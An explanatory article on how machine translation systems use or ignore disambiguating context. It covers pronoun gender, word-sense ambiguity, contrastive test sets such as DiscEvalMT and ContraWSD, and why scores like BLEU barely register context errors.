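# Context sensitivity in machine translation: whether systems use disambiguating context or default to one reading

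## Why translation needs context

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Neural networks, which learn the task from examples, became the standard method between 2016 and 2018, and their output is fluent enough that readers can miss a wrong word. One persistent kind of error involves ambiguous expressions, which have more than one correct translation until context settles which meaning is intended. These may be pronouns, nouns like *bat* or whole idioms, and the words that settle their meaning are called disambiguating context. Context sensitivity is the extent to which a translation changes when that context changes. A system without it always gives the same default reading, which is right only when the text happens to call for it.

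The difficulty is about as old as machine translation. *That was the last straw, we need more* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1953 paper by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the field's first researchers, for the observation that one language may require grammatical information that another leaves out.

### Two sources of ambiguity

Source text can be ambiguous on its own. *I have bigger fish to fry*, an example from Lee and colleagues, is figurative in a talk about work but can be literal in a kitchen, and an English speaker who hears only that sentence cannot tell which is meant. Single words can be ambiguous too, as with German *Absatz*, which can mean the heel of a shoe or a paragraph. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) quotes a sentence in which a horse rears at the touch of a spurred *Absatz*, where only "heel" makes sense.

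Other ambiguities appear only in translation. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) opens with a passage in which the European Central Bank takes an interest in bitcoin and "it" then describes the currency. The English is clear, but German has three words for *it* (*er*, *sie* and *es*), and the choice depends on the grammatical gender of the antecedent, the noun that the pronoun refers back to. Here the antecedent is *Bank*, which is feminine in German, so the translation needs *sie*. *I am a doctor* raises a similar problem because German has different words for a male and a female doctor. Translating into English can also require context. The Spanish verb *pensaba* can mean "I thought", "he thought" or "she thought", and English has to state the subject.

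A translator can sometimes preserve an ambiguity in the source text because the target language happens to have an idiom with the same two readings. Lee and colleagues gave their human judges a separate label for such cases. But a translator cannot avoid a choice that the target language forces. The German sentence will contain *er*, *sie* or *es*, and it will look fine by itself whichever one is used.

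### Where the deciding context lies

The context that settles a phrase's meaning is often in the same sentence. In two test sentences from Lee and colleagues, a small toy "fell between the cracks" of a wooden floor, and a request for promotion "fell between the cracks" because of a company's restructuring. Any system that reads the whole sentence has the information it needs to tell the literal use from the figurative one.

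A pronoun's antecedent is often in an earlier sentence. Müller and colleagues collected 12,000 cases of English *it* from film and television subtitles, along with their German translations. The antecedent was in the same sentence as the pronoun in 2,400 cases, one sentence earlier in 7,075, and further back in 2,525. They used a strict automatic filter to select the cases, so these proportions may not hold for other texts, but they show that the previous sentence does not always provide enough context.

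A German pronoun takes its gender from the German noun it refers to, so the English antecedent alone doesn't determine it. One of the subtitles reads *It could get tangled in your hair*, and the sentence before it mentions a bat. The German word for the animal is *Fledermaus*, a feminine noun, so the pronoun must be *sie*. If the translator had written *Schläger*, the masculine word for the bat that hits a ball, the matching pronoun would have been *er*, and the error would have spread to the next sentence. Researchers therefore distinguish source-side context, the earlier sentences of the original, from target-side context, the existing translation of those sentences.

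In another subtitle, the German translation of the previous sentence supplies a gender that the English lacks. Someone asks what is wrong with the door, adds *It won't open*, and then asks *Is it locked?* When translating the last question, a system that looks back one English sentence finds only another *it*. The German version of that sentence is *Sie geht nicht auf*, where the pronoun *sie* is feminine, like *Tür* ("door"), so a system that looks back at the German can identify the gender without seeing the noun.

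In some cases, even the full source text is not enough to translate a sentence correctly. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt give an English exchange about how bad "the implications" are, in which the reply is that they are devastating. French can correctly render the noun as the feminine *implications* or the masculine *effets*. The reply must begin with *elles* in the first case and *ils* in the second, and the adjective changes as well, so a system needs the earlier French sentence to choose the right forms.

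The text may also never resolve the ambiguity. For example, the speaker of *I am a doctor* may never reveal their gender. Research on context in translation mostly sets such cases aside and uses "context" to mean the other sentences of the document, as Popescu-Belis (2019) defines it in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*.

### How a system arrives at its output

A neural translation system works by computing probabilities. Write *x* for the source sentence, *C* for whatever context the system receives, and *y* for a candidate translation consisting of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ (in practice, pieces of words). The network writes from left to right. At each position it assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, conditional on *x*, on *C* and on the words it has already written. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) uses these word-by-word probabilities to compare a system's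 behavior with and without context. Multiplied together, they give the probability of the whole translation:

P(*y* | *x*, *C*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*, *C*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*, *C*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*, *C*)

A sentence-level system translates each sentence without the others, so its *C* is empty. A context-aware system also receives surrounding sentences, their translations, or both.

In the bat example, a system with no context might assign 0.6 to *Es* as the first German word, 0.2 to *Sie* and 0.1 to *Er*. These figures are invented, but their order is realistic. In the training data that Müller and colleagues used, *it* corresponded to *es* about 33 percent of the time, to *sie* 8 percent and to *er* 6 percent. The rest of the sentence, *könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*, is about equally probable after each pronoun, so the first factor in the product largely determines which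 full translation is most probable. If *C* contains the preceding German sentence, which includes *eine Fledermaus*, and the system uses context correctly, most of the probability moves to *Sie*.

A translation system has to turn its word probabilities into a single text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step; Lee and colleagues used it for both their translation models and their language models. Beam search extends several partial translations in parallel and outputs the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, so the same input can yield different translations. The method affects how much of a system's context sensitivity shows in its output. If context raises the probability of the correct pronoun, *Sie*, from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of *Es* from 0.6 to 0.5, greedy decoding still outputs *Es*, the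 same wrong pronoun as before.

### Translation models and large language models

Two kinds of network compute these probabilities. One kind, the translation model, learns mainly from sentences paired with their translations. Examples are Meta's NLLB, which covers 202 languages, and Opus MT, a collection of smaller models that each have a fixed source and target language. Translation models usually have an encoder that processes the source and a decoder that writes the translation.

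A large language model learns to continue text of all kinds, and translates when a user asks it to. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, which Lee and colleagues tested in 2023, are decoder-only models. They receive the instruction, the source sentence and any context as a single string, and generate the translation as its continuation. Müller and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a translation system is also a language model of the target language, conditioned on a source text, so the arithmetic above applies to both dedicated translation systems and large language models.

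The training differs, and this could matter a good deal for how a network uses context. Training on whole documents regularly exposes a network to pronouns together with their antecedents, while training on isolated sentence pairs does so only when both fall in the same sentence.

The distinction between translation systems and general-purpose language models has since become less clear. PaLM 2's training text already included translated material in hundreds of languages, and developers now further train large language models on translation. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) lists scores for more than a dozen such models, including TranslateGemma, Hunyuan-MT and Tower-Plus.

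### Why systems worked sentence by sentence

According to Popescu-Belis, the first neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and did badly on long sentences. Attention, introduced in 2014, let the decoder weigh different parts of the source at each step. The Transformer, a 2017 design built around attention, was much faster to train, and within a year virtually every entrant in the news task of WMT, the field's annual contest, was using it.

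Even so, machine translation continued to work one sentence at a time. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt give three reasons, starting with the data. All translated text starts out in documents, but the usual collection pipeline splits the documents into sentence pairs, removes duplicates and discards the sentence order. Second, sentences are convenient, because most make sense alone and a provider can reduce cost and waiting time by translating them in parallel. Third, the extra effort of using context hardly improved the standard quality scores.

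The authors concede that the errors may be too rare to have troubled commercial providers much. They also argue that the approach limits quality, because a system cannot recover a gender that is missing from its input, however much it improves.

Context-aware systems existed, but few reached the public. In 2017 Jörg Tiedemann and Yves Scherrer joined each sentence to the one before it and trained an ordinary network on the result; others added a second encoder for the context. *When Does Translation Require Context?* reports a check of commercial services in April 2021. Google's translation interface handled each sentence separately, and early trials suggested that Amazon's and Microsoft's did too, while DeepL's used context from other sentences.

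*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the source texts were whole documents, not divided into sentences. Most of the 36 submitted systems used large language models. For comparison, the organizers collected translations from 24 other systems, a mix of large language models and online translation services. One of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the best overall. The organizers still found weaknesses in gender choice and agreement for particular language pairs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes several candidate translations of each passage, and language models then compare them two at a time until one wins.

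By September 2026, Google Translate users on Android phones in Japan could switch between a "classic" model and an "advanced" one based on Gemini, according to 石井's *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (2026).

Giving a model a long input does not guarantee a good translation. *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the subject, reports an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in which models left out parts of a long document when they translated it in one go. Translating piece by piece within one conversation worked better, because the models could use their earlier translations as target-side context.

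### Why average scores barely register context errors

BLEU, introduced in 2002, has been the usual measure of translation quality for two decades. It calculates what share of a translation's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a human reference translation, then combines the four shares into a score from 0 to 100. COMET, introduced in 2020, is a neural network trained on human ratings to estimate how a person would rate a translation.

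For the bat sentence, BLEU penalises a harmless rewording far more than a wrong pronoun that changes what the sentence is about. The reference is *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*, which is eight tokens including the full stop. A translation that has *Es* instead of *Sie* but is otherwise identical shares 7 of 8 tokens with the reference, 6 of 7 pairs, 5 of 6 triples and 4 of 5 runs of four. The geometric mean of these shares gives a score of 84. A translation with the right pronoun but *in deinen Haaren*, which is equally good German for "in your hair", scores only 41.

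COMET penalizes rewording less, but its standard form scores each segment separately, so it can use the antecedent only if the antecedent is in that segment.

Averaging scores over a test set dilutes such errors further. In the transcribed talks that *When Does Translation Require Context?* used for testing, an automatic detector flagged only 4.5 percent of English sentences for ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can supply from what came before. The paper also compared small systems with and without context across 14 language pairs. BLEU was highest for most pairs when the system received the human translation of the preceding sentences as context, but COMET was higher for systems without context. The researchers could not tell from either score which system handled ambiguity best. With larger pretrained models, the two scores agreed more and were higher with context.

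Rarity is only part of the explanation, because BLEU does poorly even on text full of ambiguous pronouns. Müller and colleagues computed it on 12,000 subtitle sentences, each containing an ambiguous pronoun. They also measured pronoun accuracy, which is how often a system gave the correct German pronoun a higher probability than either wrong one in an otherwise identical sentence. The results below are for four of their 2018 systems, all of the recurrent type that preceded the Transformer.

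| System | BLEU | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 19.4 | 44% |
| Previous sentence joined on | 20.2 | 53% |
| Extra encoder for context | 19.2 | 55% |
| Extra encoder, shared parameters | 20.1 | 60% |

A developer relying on BLEU would have picked the second system and rejected the third as worse than using no context, even though the third got 11 percentage points more of the pronouns right than the sentence-level system did.

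## How a contrastive test is built and scored

The pronoun accuracies in the last table come from a contrastive test, in which the system scores translations it is given instead of producing its own. For each item, the tester supplies candidate translations of one sentence that differ only in the expression under test, and compares the probabilities the system assigns them. A right and a wrong candidate form a contrastive pair. Contrastive accuracy is the share of items in which the system gives the right candidate a higher probability than every wrong one.

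### Scoring one item

The usual score is the average log-probability per word. In the notation of the previous section:

score(*y* | *x*, *C*) = (1/*n*) × [log P(*y*₁ | *x*, *C*) + log P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*, *C*) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*, *C*)]

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) write the rule this way in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, with the source sentence as the only input. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. Because no probability exceeds 1, the logarithms are zero or negative, and the better candidate is the one with the score closer to zero.

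*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) reprints an English–French item. The first sentence is *It's been a while since I last went to the river*, and its French translation contains the feminine noun *rivière*. The second sentence is *It feels great to finally see it*. The right translation is *C'est chouette de la voir enfin*, and the wrong one replaces *la* with the masculine *le*. The probabilities below are invented examples for a system whose input includes the French translation of the first sentence.

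| Word | Probability in the *la* version | Logarithm | Probability in the *le* version | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C'est | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| chouette | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| de | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| **la** / **le** | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| voir | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| enfin | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
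| Sum | | −6.65 | | −7.45 |
| Sum divided by 7 | | **−0.95** | | **−1.06** |

The *la* version scores higher, so the item counts as correct. The colloquial *chouette* ("great") is improbable, but it lowers both candidates' scores by the same amount. The values for *voir* differ a little between the two columns because each word's probability depends on the words before it.

Dividing by seven changes nothing here, but it matters when the candidates differ in length, which happens easily because networks split rarer words into pieces. Every extra piece adds a negative number, so a plain sum favors the shorter candidate. The average can err toward the longer one, because the second piece of a word is often nearly certain given the first, which raises the average. For example, if one candidate has a sum of −6.0 over six pieces and the other has −6.3 over seven (these numbers are also invented),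 the sum favors the first, while the average favors the second, at −0.9 against −1.0.

Accuracy also ignores the margin, so a win by 0.11 counts the same as a win by 0.001. A win also doesn't mean that the system would have written the winning sentence itself, as a later section discusses.

### From grammar errors to context

Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, brought the method to machine translation from earlier work on language models. A neural network can score any pair of sentences, whereas earlier phrase-based systems often could not produce the human reference translation and so could not score it. Sennrich's test set, LingEval97, contains about 97,000 English–German pairs. Sennrich generated them from 22,191 sentences of the WMT test sets, using simple rules that introduce five kinds of error: an article of the wrong gender, a verb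 in the wrong number, a wrong verb particle, an added or missing negation, and two swapped letters in a name.

Sennrich used the pairs to compare a system that writes German in word pieces with two that write it letter by letter. Their BLEU scores on the 2016 test sentences were within a point of each other, at 26.7, 26.0 and 26.2. The contrastive pairs showed larger differences. The letter-based systems did better on unfamiliar names, with 98.6 and 98.3 percent against 96.1 for the word-piece system. They did worse when more than 15 words separated subject and verb, choosing the right verb form in 85.2 and 82.3 percent of cases against 90.7.

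The margins behind such figures can be small. For one sentence about playing in the Swedish league, a letter-based system gave the correct singular verb *hat* a cost of 0.149 and the incorrect plural *haben* 0.137. Cost is the score with its sign reversed, so lower is better, and the item counted as an error by 0.012.

A sentence-level system could in principle get every one of these items right, because the plural verb is wrong in any document and a missing *nicht* contradicts the English sentence itself. ContraWSD, a test set from 2017, comes closer to testing the use of context. As Popescu-Belis describes it, the wrong candidate contains a different translation of an ambiguous German word. That candidate may be a good sentence that is wrong only for the meaning the word has in that place. The clue can still be in the same sentence, though, and Post and Junczys-Dowmunt point out that ContraWSD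 was not designed to test document context.

### The balanced design

*Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues, 2017) introduced an English-to-French test now usually cited as DiscEvalMT. In every item, the previous sentence is needed to identify the correct translation. According to the *Dataset Card for DiscEvalMT*, Bawden, a bilingual native speaker of English, wrote the items by hand, modelling them on film subtitles, and native speakers of French checked them.

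The river item belongs to a block of four. All four items have the same two English sentences and two candidates, and differ only in the French translation of the first sentence.

| French for "river" in the first sentence | Gender | Right pronoun | Result for a system that always prefers *le* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *rivière* ("river") | feminine | *la* | wrong |
| *fleuve* ("large river") | masculine | *le* | right |
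| *piscine* ("swimming pool") | feminine | *la* | wrong |
| *cinéma* ("cinema") | masculine | *le* | right |

Suppose the system in the worked example received no context and gave *la* a probability of 0.15 and *le* 0.55. The candidates would then score −1.12 and −0.92 in every item of the block, because the system's input would be the same each time. It would choose *le* throughout and get two of the four items right. If it defaulted to *la* instead, it would get the other two right. Every system without context therefore scores exactly 50 percent, whichever reading it defaults to.

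Bawden and colleagues deliberately include *piscine* and *cinéma* as bad translations of "river" and call the matching pronouns "semi-correct". A system could pass the *rivière* item merely because its training data often paired "river" with feminine pronouns, but it can't pass the *piscine* item that way. A translator who has written *piscine* has to continue with *la*, so these items measure whether a system follows the preceding French text.

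The pronoun set has 50 such blocks, or 200 items. The word-choice set also has 200 items, in 100 blocks of two. One block uses the sentence *It's a little steeper than I was expecting*. The right French word is *cher* ("expensive") after a question about a price of £50, and *raide* ("steep") after a question about someone's feet. The right answer for each item is the wrong answer for the other. In this set, the disambiguating context may be in the English, the French or both.

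Bawden and colleagues tested a sentence-level system and eleven context-aware variants, all recurrent networks trained on subtitles. The sentence-level system scored 50.0 percent on both sets, as the design guarantees. It defaulted to the masculine in four blocks out of five, so it got 80 percent of the masculine pronouns right and 20 percent of the feminine ones.

The best variant reached 72.5 percent on pronouns and 57 percent on word choice. It had an extra encoder for the previous English sentence and translated both sentences together, so the French of the first was available when it reached the pronoun. It scored 77 percent on items with accurate antecedents and 68 percent on those with inexact ones, so its success didn't depend on having the expected noun, although an odd noun evidently made the task harder.

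The English is the same throughout a pronoun block, so variants without target-side context had little information for telling its items apart. Three that received the previous English sentence through a second encoder scored exactly 50.0. A fourth, which read the two English sentences as one string, scored 52.0, although it too should have had no way to distinguish the items.

Three others received the previous French sentence through a second encoder and scored between 47 and 49. A system that ignores context can't score below 50, so the French context must have changed some of the rankings, slightly more often for the worse than for the better. These systems are sensitive to context but don't use it correctly.

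The 57 percent accuracy on word choice is a weak result, because a system that ignores context gets one of the two items in each block right and so scores 50 percent. With 114 right answers in 100 blocks, the blocks with both items right outnumber those with both wrong by only 14.

Later systems improved on pronouns well before they improved on word choice. According to Ataee and colleagues, the best system in a 2020 comparison, which joined the two sentences in both languages, got 82 percent of the pronouns and 55 percent of the word choices right.

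Large language models changed both figures, but under a different scoring rule. Popescu-Belis had noted that contrastive scoring requires access to a system's probabilities, which online services don't reveal. Ataee and colleagues therefore showed 12 large language models both candidates and asked for the number of the right one. On the half of the items held out for the final test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose correctly for 97 percent of pronouns and 96 percent of word choices. Its prompt led it through the reasoning and, for pronouns, told it to find the text in the first English sentence that the pronoun refers to. With the plainest prompt, it got 90 and 94 percent. The first pair of figures thus measures what the model can do when someone points it to the clue. The items have also been public for years, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

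A model asked to answer with an option's number may favor whichever option comes first or second, a problem that doesn't arise when probabilities are compared. Ataee and colleagues therefore presented every item twice, with the order reversed, and computed an inconsistency score: the difference between the accuracies in the two orders, divided by their sum. With the reasoning prompt, Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) had an accuracy of 0.50 and an inconsistency of 0.98, which means it was right about 99 percent of the time when the answer was in one position and 1 percent when it was in the other. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished this position bias from a translation model's defaulting to one reading, which also gives 50 percent.

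### Forms of address, missing words and names

DiscEvalMT is small and tests phenomena chosen in advance. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, began by looking for the errors. They had a sentence-level Transformer translate 2,000 pairs of consecutive English subtitles into Russian, and human judges rated the results. In 7 percent of the pairs, each translation was acceptable alone but the two did not fit together. Of these failures, 37 percent involved deixis (words such as *I* and *you* whose reference depends on the situation), 29 percent ellipsis, and 14 percent inconsistent repetition of names or phrases. Only 6 percent involved pronouns with an antecedent, the subject of most earlier tests.

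The English–Russian test set contains 6,000 items covering the three largest groups. Each item has three sentences of context. As in DiscEvalMT, every wrong candidate is a plausible translation of its sentence in isolation.

The 3,000 deixis items concern forms of address. Russian has an informal and a formal *you*, and a speaker who uses one should normally keep to it. The researchers took passages that use one form consistently and rewrote each in the other form. They then switched the form in the last sentence of each version to create the wrong candidates. Both forms are right equally often, so a system that ignores context scores 50 percent. The researchers removed passages with words like *sir* or *honey*, which would reveal the right form. The test therefore measures whether a system repeats the form already in use, not whether it can infer the right form from the relationship between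 the speakers.

Another 2,000 items test names. Voita (2019) gives the example of *Fran* in a blog post about the work. The name has three possible Russian spellings, and the correct candidate repeats the one that appears in the context.

The remaining 1,000 items test ellipsis. In half of them, the missing words determine a grammatical ending. For example, someone asks *have you been to her home?* and adds *Her work?* In Russian, "work" needs a case ending that depends on the omitted verb, but a sentence-level system instead produced the form for a grammatical subject. In the other half, English *do* stands in for a verb that Russian has to spell out. After *you saw what happened*, the sentence *We all did* means "we all saw", but the sentence-level system wrote *khoteli*, "wanted". The wrong candidates in these items use verbs from the ten most common Russian translations of *do*, with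 the same ending as the right verb.

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, of three of the 2019 systems. One is a Transformer that receives the sentences joined together. CADec, the researchers' own system, drafts each sentence without context and then revises the draft using the earlier sentences and their translations.

| Test | Items | Sentence-level | Joined sentences | CADec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
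| Forms of address | 3,000 | 50.0 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Names | 2,000 | 45.9 | 47.5 | 58.1 |
| Ellipsis: noun ending | 500 | 53.0 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
| Ellipsis: verb | 500 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 80.0 |

The sizes for the first two tests each include 500 items that the researchers used for tuning and left out of the scores. CADec and the sentence-level system had nearly the same BLEU score, 32.38 and 32.40, and the system with joined sentences scored lower, at 31.56.

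Another system, a recurrent network that could look back only one sentence, provides a check on the design. On forms of address, it scored 83.0 percent when the last relevant clue was in the previous sentence, 50.1 percent when it was two sentences back and 50.0 percent when it was three back. The score fell to chance when the clue was out of reach, as it should in a test where only context helps.

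It is harder to tell from these scores which context a system has used. In a follow-up the same year, *Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) built DocRepair, a model that has no access to the English source. It takes four Russian sentences that a sentence-level system translated separately and rewrites them so that they fit together. DocRepair scored higher than CADec on forms of address (91.8 percent), names (80.6) and noun endings (86.4), and lower only on missing verbs (75.2 against 80.0). Earlier Russian text is therefore enough for most of these items, so a high score is evidence that a system uses target-side context, but not that it uses the earlier English.

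### From a score to a claim about context

A high score shows that a system uses context only if the wrong candidate is wrong, only context separates it from the right one, and we know what a system without context would score. Each of these assumptions fails for some of the tests.

In one word-choice item, someone asks *What's crazy about me?* and then *Is this crazy?* French has two everyday words for "crazy", *dingue* and *fou*. If the first question has *dingue*, the test counts *fou* in the second as an error, and the twin item reverses the two words. Bawden and colleagues acknowledge that the words are synonyms, but argue that the French must repeat the word because the English does. That is a reasonable view of good style, but a translation with *fou* keeps the meaning, while one that calls a steep slope "expensive" doesn't. Each counts as one error in the accuracy figure.

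In some LingEval97 items, the translation marked wrong can also be correct. For example, German needs a masculine or feminine article for "the 20-year-old", and the English sentence may not show which. Mainly to allow for such items, Sennrich estimated that a human could score between 98.5 and 99.9 percent, depending on the type of error. Voita and colleagues tried to prevent the problem in their Russian test on forms of address. They asked native speakers whether both versions of each passage sounded natural, and dropped the 5.5 percent in which one or both did not.

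When researchers produce wrong candidates automatically, context may not be the only thing that separates them from the correct one. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) scored four open large language models with the same kind of contrastive test in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. For part of their data, they took human translations and replaced the context-dependent word with one drawn at random from other items of the same type. As they acknowledge, this procedure doesn't ensure that the new word fits its sentence grammatically. If a plural subject ends up with a singular verb, a system can reject the candidate without looking at any other sentence. They compensated by adding more wrong candidates, up to eight per item, which makes the test harder but doesn't isolate the use of context any better. The flaw matters less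 for their study, which compares each model with an altered version of itself, than it would for a claim about how well the models use context.

The balanced design fixes chance at 50 percent, but many tests don't have that design. In the Russian test on missing verbs, a random guess among the right verb and up to ten wrong ones would succeed roughly one time in ten. The sentence-level system got 28.4 percent because some verbs are more probable than others even without context. A system that scored 45 percent on this test would be well ahead of a system that sees no context, but someone who assumed a chance level of 50 percent would dismiss it. On names, the sentence-level system got 45.9 percent, since some items have more than one wrong spelling. The joined-sentence system's 47.5 percent is therefore a tiny gain, even though it is below 50.

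In the pronoun test of Müller and colleagues, *er*, *sie* and *es* are each right in a third of the items, but their sentence-level system scored 44 percent, not the 33 percent expected by chance. When a test's design doesn't fix the chance level, the only safe comparison is with how a system that receives no context scores on the same items.

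## Default readings of ambiguous words

A system may keep its default reading, the one it chooses without disambiguating context, even when the context calls for another. Ambiguous words are useful for studying this because the disambiguating context is usually in the same sentence, so even a sentence-level system receives it. An error therefore reflects how the network weighs its input, whereas an error on a pronoun may only mean that the antecedent was in text the system did not receive.

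### What a system can do with an ambiguous word

The German noun *Schlange* can mean a snake or a queue. The sentence *Ich habe eine Schlange gesehen* ("I saw a ...") doesn't show which is meant, so "snake" is a reasonable default. The default does no harm until the context contradicts it. *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings* (Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich, 2017) uses a sentence in which a traveller takes out a passport and joins the *Schlange für Extranjeros*. A system that writes "snake" here has failed to override its default. Other defaults include translating English *it* as *es* and reading an idiom literally.

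Single words, like some idioms, can stay ambiguous in translation. The German word *Stelle* can mean a job or a place, and English "position" covers both. Rios, Müller and Sennrich (2018), in *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18*, dropped *Stelle* from their test because they could not mark "position" as right or wrong. Grammar occasionally preserves ambiguity too. Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*, give the example *The battery didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small*. Both nouns are feminine in French, so *elle* could refer to either.

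A system could also offer several translations and let the user choose, as a dictionary does. This suits a sentence that is translated alone and has no clue to the intended meaning, but it would be clutter in the sentence about the passport. Word-sense tests rarely reward this approach. *The MUCOW test suite at WMT 2019* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2019) counts an output as wrong if it contains both a right and a wrong translation of the ambiguous word.

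### How a default arises

Suppose, for illustration, that *Schlange* means "snake" in 70 percent of the training sentences that contain it and "queue" in the other 30 percent. When a sentence gives no clue to the meaning, a well-trained network gives the two readings probabilities close to 0.7 and 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely word, so it outputs "snake" for all of these sentences, not just 70 percent of them.

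Without context to settle the meaning, always choosing the more common sense gives a system the best chance of translating any single sentence correctly. If a word means "snake" 70 percent of the time, a system that always writes "snake" is right 70 percent of the time, while one that picks between the two senses at random in the same proportions is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Over many texts, however, the rarer sense disappears from the translations unless the system uses context to identify it.

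Bayes' rule gives the strength that the context needs:

P(queue | context) / P(snake | context) = P(queue) / P(snake) × P(context | queue) / P(context | snake)

The last ratio is the strength of the clue, or how many times more often such a context occurs with the queue sense than with the snake sense. The starting odds for "queue" are 30 to 70, so the clue has to favor it by more than 70/30, or about 2.3 to 1, before the output changes. If a sense makes up 2 percent of the training cases, the clue has to favor it by more than 98/2, or 49 to 1.

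| Share of the rarer sense in training | Clue needed to change the output | Probability of that sense after a 10-to-1 clue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | more than 2.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 10% | more than 9 to 1 | 53% |
| 2% | more than 49 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.1% | more than 999 to 1 | 1% |

If two independent clues each favour a sense by 10 to 1, together they favour it by 100 to 1. A sense with a 2 percent probability before the clues would then rise to 67 percent. Neighbouring words are rarely independent, so a second clue on the same topic counts for less.

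The formula describes the word probabilities a translation network should reach if training has gone well, not a calculation the network performs. Some errors on rare senses are therefore unavoidable, because when the clue is weak and the sense is very rare, the common sense really is more likely. In the passport sentence, however, the clue is strong. People join queues with passports in hand and hardly ever join snakes, so the true ratio is enormous, and a system that writes "snake" has badly underestimated it. Such underestimates are more likely for rare senses, which already need stronger evidence, because the network has seen few examples of the contexts they appear in.

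Decoding selects among words, so it can output the less probable sense of an ambiguous word when the probability of the other sense is split between synonyms. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "snake", 0.33 to "queue" and 0.27 to "line", greedy decoding outputs "snake", although the waiting sense has a total probability of 0.60.

### Ignored context and outweighed context

When a system keeps its default reading against the context, either the clue had no effect on the network's probabilities, or it moved them towards the right reading but not far enough to change the output. In the third row of the table, for example, the clue raises the probability of the rare sense from 2 to 17 percent, but the output stays the same.

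When a system gives an ambiguous word its default reading despite a clue to the right one, it may not use the clue at all, or it may respond too weakly to change its choice. The translation is the same in both cases, but a tester with access to the probabilities can distinguish them by scoring the right and wrong candidates with and without the clue. A system that doesn't use the clue has to learn to connect it with the ambiguous word, whereas one that already responds to it may only need more examples of the rare sense or a plainer hint from the user.

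Outputs alone, taken over a whole test, give some indication of whether a system ignores context. A system that did would translate each ambiguous word the same way throughout. One that used context but favored a default should get rare senses right when the clues are strong, and its accuracy should fall gradually as senses get rarer.

### ContraWSD and its successors

The German–English part of ContraWSD has about 7,200 items covering 84 word senses, and the German–French part has about 6,700 items covering 71. For the passport sentence, Rios and colleagues supply wrong translations in which the traveller gets in the "snake" or the "serpent". Each sense has up to 100 items, however rare it is, so a system that always prefers the most common sense does no better than guessing.

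Two recurrent networks trained on 2.1 million sentence pairs in 2017 chose correctly in 71 percent of German–English items and 70 percent of German–French items. One human judge per language pair, who worked through 100 to 150 items without seeing the surrounding document, scored about 96 and 93 percent respectively. Some human errors were almost unavoidable. For example, *Sehen Sie die Muster?* can mean "Do you see the patterns?" or "Do you see the examples?"

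The accuracies vary widely with the number of times a sense occurred in the training data, as these bands from the results show:

| Occurrences of the sense in training | German–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 86% | 93% |
| 201–500 | 78% | 84% |
| 21–50 | 41% | 53% |
| 0–20 | 31% | 49% |

The decline is roughly what we would expect if defaults outweigh context, though it is uneven from band to band. In the lowest German–English band, the networks can barely tell senses apart. Items have 3.5 wrong candidates on average, so random guessing would get at least a fifth of them right.

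ContraWSD may make the systems look somewhat better than they are, because "got in the snake" is an odd phrase regardless of the German source. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) object in *DIBIMT* that a network could give such candidates low scores simply because they are bad English.

The 2018 follow-up avoids this problem by having systems write their own translations. Its 3,249 sentences cover 20 ambiguous German nouns with 45 senses in total. A program searches the output for known right and wrong translations of the noun, and a person judges the cases the program can't decide, about 5 percent. The University of Edinburgh's 2016 neural system got 81 percent right, and its 2017 successor got 86 percent. The best 2018 entry, from RWTH Aachen, reached nearly 94 percent.

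More training data accounts for part of the rise, since a large new collection of web text became available in 2018. Rios and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. One 2018 entry beat the 2017 Edinburgh system by two points without using the new collection. Another used a shallow recurrent network much like Edinburgh's 2016 system and scored about the same as that system, at 82 percent. Most of the 2018 entries were deeper networks or Transformers.

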